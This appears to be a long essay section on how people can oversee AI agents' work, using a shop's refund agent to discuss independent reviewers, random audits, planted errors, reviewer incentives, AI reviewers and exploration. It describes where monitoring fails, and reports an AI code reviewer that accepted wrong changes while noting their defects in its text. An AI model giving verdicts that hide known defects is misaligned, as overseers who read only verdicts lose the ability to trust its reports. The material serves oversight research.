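*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives some evidence that stating such rules helps, although it tested AI reviewers, not people. In each experiment, the reviewers looked at five short functions, each with one planted bug. They caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on how clearly the code hinted at the rule it broke. When a bug broke an unwritten convention, the code looked sound, and the reviewer raised some other plausible concern. In an earlier version of the experiment, the reviewer compared the code with its written description, so the test accidentally showed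 the value of writing rules down.

### A reviewer who did not set the task

A second person can look at the work with fresh eyes, which the manager can't do after helping to plan it. The reviewer should get the original instruction, the order records and the list of refunds, but not the agent's explanations or the manager's opinion. They write down what they think the instruction means, check the refunds against that, and only then read the plan. If they take "billed twice" to mean two charges for the same order, they will easily see that the agent's plan uses a different meaning.

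Recchia and colleagues argue that the ideal judge doesn't know which answer the AI prefers, because knowing or even guessing it can influence them before they check anything. In a small example from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four people in each group, the narrower spread could be chance, and agreement isn't necessarily a sign of error.

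Sometimes the reviewer can't avoid knowing the agent's answer. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with a language model, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Those who read both sides were more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison and found no significant benefit overall. A reviewer could ask for the strongest argument against refunding the two-item customers.

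A second review roughly doubles the work of checking and may add little if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites mixed evidence from people searching images for rare targets. A second searcher reduced the problem of missed targets in one study but not in another.

### Random audits

A random audit is a standard check that doesn't depend on someone deciding to look. The shop lists all completed runs, uses random numbers to choose some, and compares each chosen run with the original instruction and the records. The reviewer must not swap a chosen run for an easier one, because errors may be more common in long runs.

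If 2% of runs contain an error and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors in the runs they examine, each audit has a 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8% chance of finding one. The chance that 50 audits all find nothing is 0.992^50, or about 67%, so the chance of finding at least one error is about 33%.

Both assumptions are realistic for some work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models, in which 1.47% contained made-up statements and 3.45% left something out. The 40% figure is close to the share of silent defects that people fixed in the coding experiment. The table shows how the results change with different numbers.

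| Change | Error rate in audited runs | Errors the reviewer catches | Runs audited | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 40% | 50 | 33% |
| Better reviewer | 2% | 80% | 50 | 55% |
| Perfect reviewer | 2% | 100% | 50 | 64% |
| More audits | 2% | 40% | 100 | 55% |
| Better reviewer and more audits | 2% | 80% | 100 | 80% |
| Riskiest runs only | 10% | 40% | 50 | 87% |

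An audit of 50 runs will usually find no errors even though one run in 50 is wrong, so a clean audit is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. To have a 95% chance of finding an error, the first reviewer would need to audit 373 runs, which would take nearly five weeks of full-time work at half an hour per run.

Doubling the reviewer's hit rate helps about as much as doubling the number of audits. Spending an hour on each run instead of half an hour is therefore worthwhile only if it at least doubles the hit rate.

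The biggest gain in the table comes from auditing runs that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 runs contain 20 errors, and the shop can pick out 100 runs that contain 10 of them. Auditing 50 of those 100 gives an 87% chance of finding an error, as shown in the last row. But if the shop audits only runs from that group, nobody will find the other 10 errors or learn that the shop has misjudged the risks. Moving 10 of the 50 audits to the remaining 900 runs lowers the chance of finding an error only to 81%.

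Jain and colleagues found such a concentration of errors. Their AI checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences, and they measured its confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and seeing how often the verdicts agreed. It was wrong on 12.3% of all the sentences, but on 39.5% of the 280 where it was least confident. Those 280 sentences, 15% of the total, contained nearly half of its errors. People were more accurate than the AI on those sentences, though less accurate overall. An audit guided only by confidence would miss the remaining errors, which were in sentences where the AI was more confident.

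*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also concludes that people should get the cases where the AI is uncertain. In the study, people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

Partnership on AI's criteria for monitoring include the stakes and reversibility of an action. These indicate how much damage an error would do, but not how likely it is. An audit of the largest refunds may find fewer errors than an audit of randomly chosen ones but save more money, so the choice depends on which the shop wants more.

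Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. One possible reason is that the second system's errors were easier to locate.

Large developers check only a tiny share of transcripts by hand. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of these after software has filtered and summarised them.

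### Why people miss rare errors

The audit formula treats the reviewer's hit rate as fixed, but that rate may fall as errors become rarer. In an experiment by Wolfe and others that imitated baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. If it applied to agents' errors, reviewers would miss a larger share of an agent's errors when it made fewer of them.

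*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites high miss rates even among professionals, as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Their targets are much rarer than those in most experiments. In North America, for example, three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer are likely to have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

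When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and look at fewer objects. They also become less willing to report a target, which lowers their hit rate and their false-alarm rate. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes both changes in studies that compared searches with targets in about 2% of images and in about 50%.

Making people search longer doesn't solve the problem. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Rewards can help, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

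Reading a trace differs from searching an image because a screener knows what a gun looks like, while a wrong refund can look exactly like a right one. Becker and colleagues note that the effect also appears when drivers look for hazards, so it isn't confined to still images. But none of these studies had people read text for errors of reasoning, so the size of the effect in that task is unknown.

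### Planting errors

Planted errors give reviewers a reason to keep looking and let the shop measure how much they catch. Someone copies a finished run, plants an error in the copy, and mixes it with the real runs awaiting review. After the review, they tell the reviewer which run was altered and what was wrong with it, and make sure nobody pays the altered refund.

Airport security already does something similar. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener immediately if they detect it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

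Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their third experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in about one display in ten. Adding displays with a planted target, followed by feedback, raised the share of targets found in the other displays from 68% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that people were less likely to overlook the target entirely.

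In an earlier experiment with 160 people, planting targets helped people find only the kinds that were planted. When all the planted targets were Ts, people got no better at finding Os. If this holds for agents' work, a shop that plants only wrong amounts will train reviewers to look for those, so it should also plant lapses, such as an April refund late in a run, and mistakes, such as a plan that covers two-item customers.

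Other results are less encouraging. In an earlier attempt by Wolfe and others, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the hit rate but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets was no better than having two people screen, though it may still be better than having one person screen without planted targets.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two ways to plant errors in AI output that people check. An organisation can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers, but the resulting errors may not resemble the AI's own. Or it can reuse real errors that people have already corrected, which look natural but are limited in supply. Mixing the two kinds makes planted errors harder to recognise. A reviewer should be able to identify a planted error only by doing the check.

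If the reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimated hit rate is 40%, although with so few planted errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The shop can divide the number of real errors found by this rate to estimate how many exist. If the reviewer finds 4 real errors in 500 audited runs, the estimated total is about 10, or 2% of runs. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier, the hit rate will look too high and the estimate of real errors will be too low. Unlike capture and recapture, this method doesn't require a second reviewer.

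### What attention costs

Paying people to check agents' work carefully gets more expensive as the agents improve. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox in work summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

For example, suppose that checking a refund takes 50 cents' worth of effort and always reveals any error. The shop can't observe the effort, so it pays the reviewer a bonus for each correct refund. If 2% of the agent's refunds are wrong, checking changes the outcome for one refund in 50, so the bonus must be at least $25 to make checking worth the reviewer's effort. If only 0.2% are wrong, it must be at least $250. The shop would have to pay this on nearly every refund, including those that were already correct, to prevent an occasional $40 loss.

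Yin and colleagues prove a general version. If reviewers are risk-neutral and their pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the pay needed to keep them making an effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. For any other payment rule based only on correctness, they prove that the required pay grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, which is slower but still has no limit as p approaches zero. Random spot checks don't avoid this, because the reviewer's effort still rarely affects whether the checked result is correct.

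Planted errors give reviewers a reason to keep checking even when the agent rarely errs. If a shop plants an error in 5% of refunds and pays the reviewer $10 for each one caught, the reviewer earns an average of 50 cents per refund checked. The shop also has to pay for making the planted errors and for the time reviewers spend on them.

The proof assumes that people make an effort only for money, but many reviewers also care about doing the job well. Paying them more may not be enough if they don't know how to find the error, and bonuses can have side effects. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses that varied with the case improved the joint performance of people and AI, but people had to make more mental effort and completed fewer tasks. The bonuses could also lead people to overrule the AI when its judgment was better than theirs.

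Checking an agent's work takes less attention if its weaknesses are predictable. According to Wharton, organisations benefit when an AI is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, because people can concentrate on the weak ones. An agent that always gets amounts right but often mishandles partial refunds might need less checking overall than one that makes fewer errors but in unpredictable places.

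Reviewers also need to keep their skills. A mathematical model in *The Institutional Window* (2026) assumes that people learn from handling the AI's failures and lose skill when they leave the work to it. In the model, the more reliable the AI is, the larger the share of cases people must work themselves to keep the same level of skill. The model's estimate for radiology is more than nine in ten cases. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the shop may need its staff to process some refunds by hand even when the agent could do them all.

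### AI reviewers that point to suspect steps

An AI reviewer can read a whole trace and mark the steps that look wrong, so a person knows where to look. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so using several systems can catch many more errors than using one. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it isn't clear how many correct passages a person would also have to check to find those 93 errors.

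All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Adding another similar reviewer may not help catch these. A person working from a list of what the paper should contain has a better chance of noticing that something is missing.

An AI reviewer's comments can be more useful than its verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models reviewed software changes that looked plausible but were wrong. One model accepted 28 wrong changes at its high effort setting, but it described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have accepted these changes because it decided that the task didn't require the behaviour in question. An overseer who read only the verdicts would not learn about those defects.

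In 216 of the 232 cases where the models rejected a change, they gave evidence that a person could check, either a specific input with its output or a command they had run with its result. The manager could ask for similar evidence, such as the order record, the refund call, and the rule that the refund breaks for that order.

AI reviewers can also mislead people. Jain and colleagues gave people ten forms of AI help with checking facts. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quotations. Accuracy was 91.3% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people with this evidence decided the rest, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate.

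Hints about where to look can waste time even when they come without a verdict on the answer. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, half of the participants also got a list of questions to research, written by the same model that had given the answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy and slightly reduced it in the first wave of participants, from 74% to 72%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

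The AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the agent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* tested four models from three families and still found that detection depended on whether the code contained hints of the broken rule. A reviewer that uses a different model is useful, but it also needs the shop's own definition of "billed twice".

A person who checks only the steps an AI marks will miss errors in the other steps. Suppose someone working alone catches 40% of errors of every kind. If an AI marks 71% of the errors and the person recognises 80% of those, they catch 57% overall. But for any kind of error that the AI never marks, their catch rate falls from 40% to zero. To prevent this, the person should also check a random sample of unmarked steps, preferably before seeing the AI's marks.

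### Planning time to explore

Most of these checks require knowing what kind of error to look for. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, because developers design agents to handle varied tasks without step-by-step instructions. Testing every combination would also be too expensive for most organisations.

People can find unlisted errors by exploring. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a talk by Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University about users who experiment with algorithms and compare what they find. Eslami argues that these users often uncover harms that formal audits miss. Their advantage over auditors is that they experience the effects themselves. The shop could get some of the same benefit by including someone who answers customers' complaints.

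An organisation can schedule time for people to explore an agent's work without specifying what to look for. The shop might give someone who knows the business two hours a month, with 20 randomly chosen runs and no checklist. They could follow whatever seems odd, ask the agent to repeat a step with a different customer, or open the records in another program. They should look at the records and results before reading the agent's explanation, and write down anything they can't explain, even if they don't yet know whether it's an error.

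The audit formula estimates the chance that this time will reveal an unknown kind of error. If the error affects 5% of runs and the explorer recognises it half the time, checking 20 runs a month has about a 40% chance of revealing it in the first month and a 78% chance within three months. If it affects only one run in 1,000, the chance is about 1% a month, and the shop will probably learn about it from a customer first.

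Exploration is hard to justify by counting errors, because a session may find none and a checklist will find more of the familiar kinds. It is fairer to count the new kinds of error that exploration finds. Once an explorer has found a new kind, someone can write a test for it and include examples among the planted errors, and the next session can look for others.
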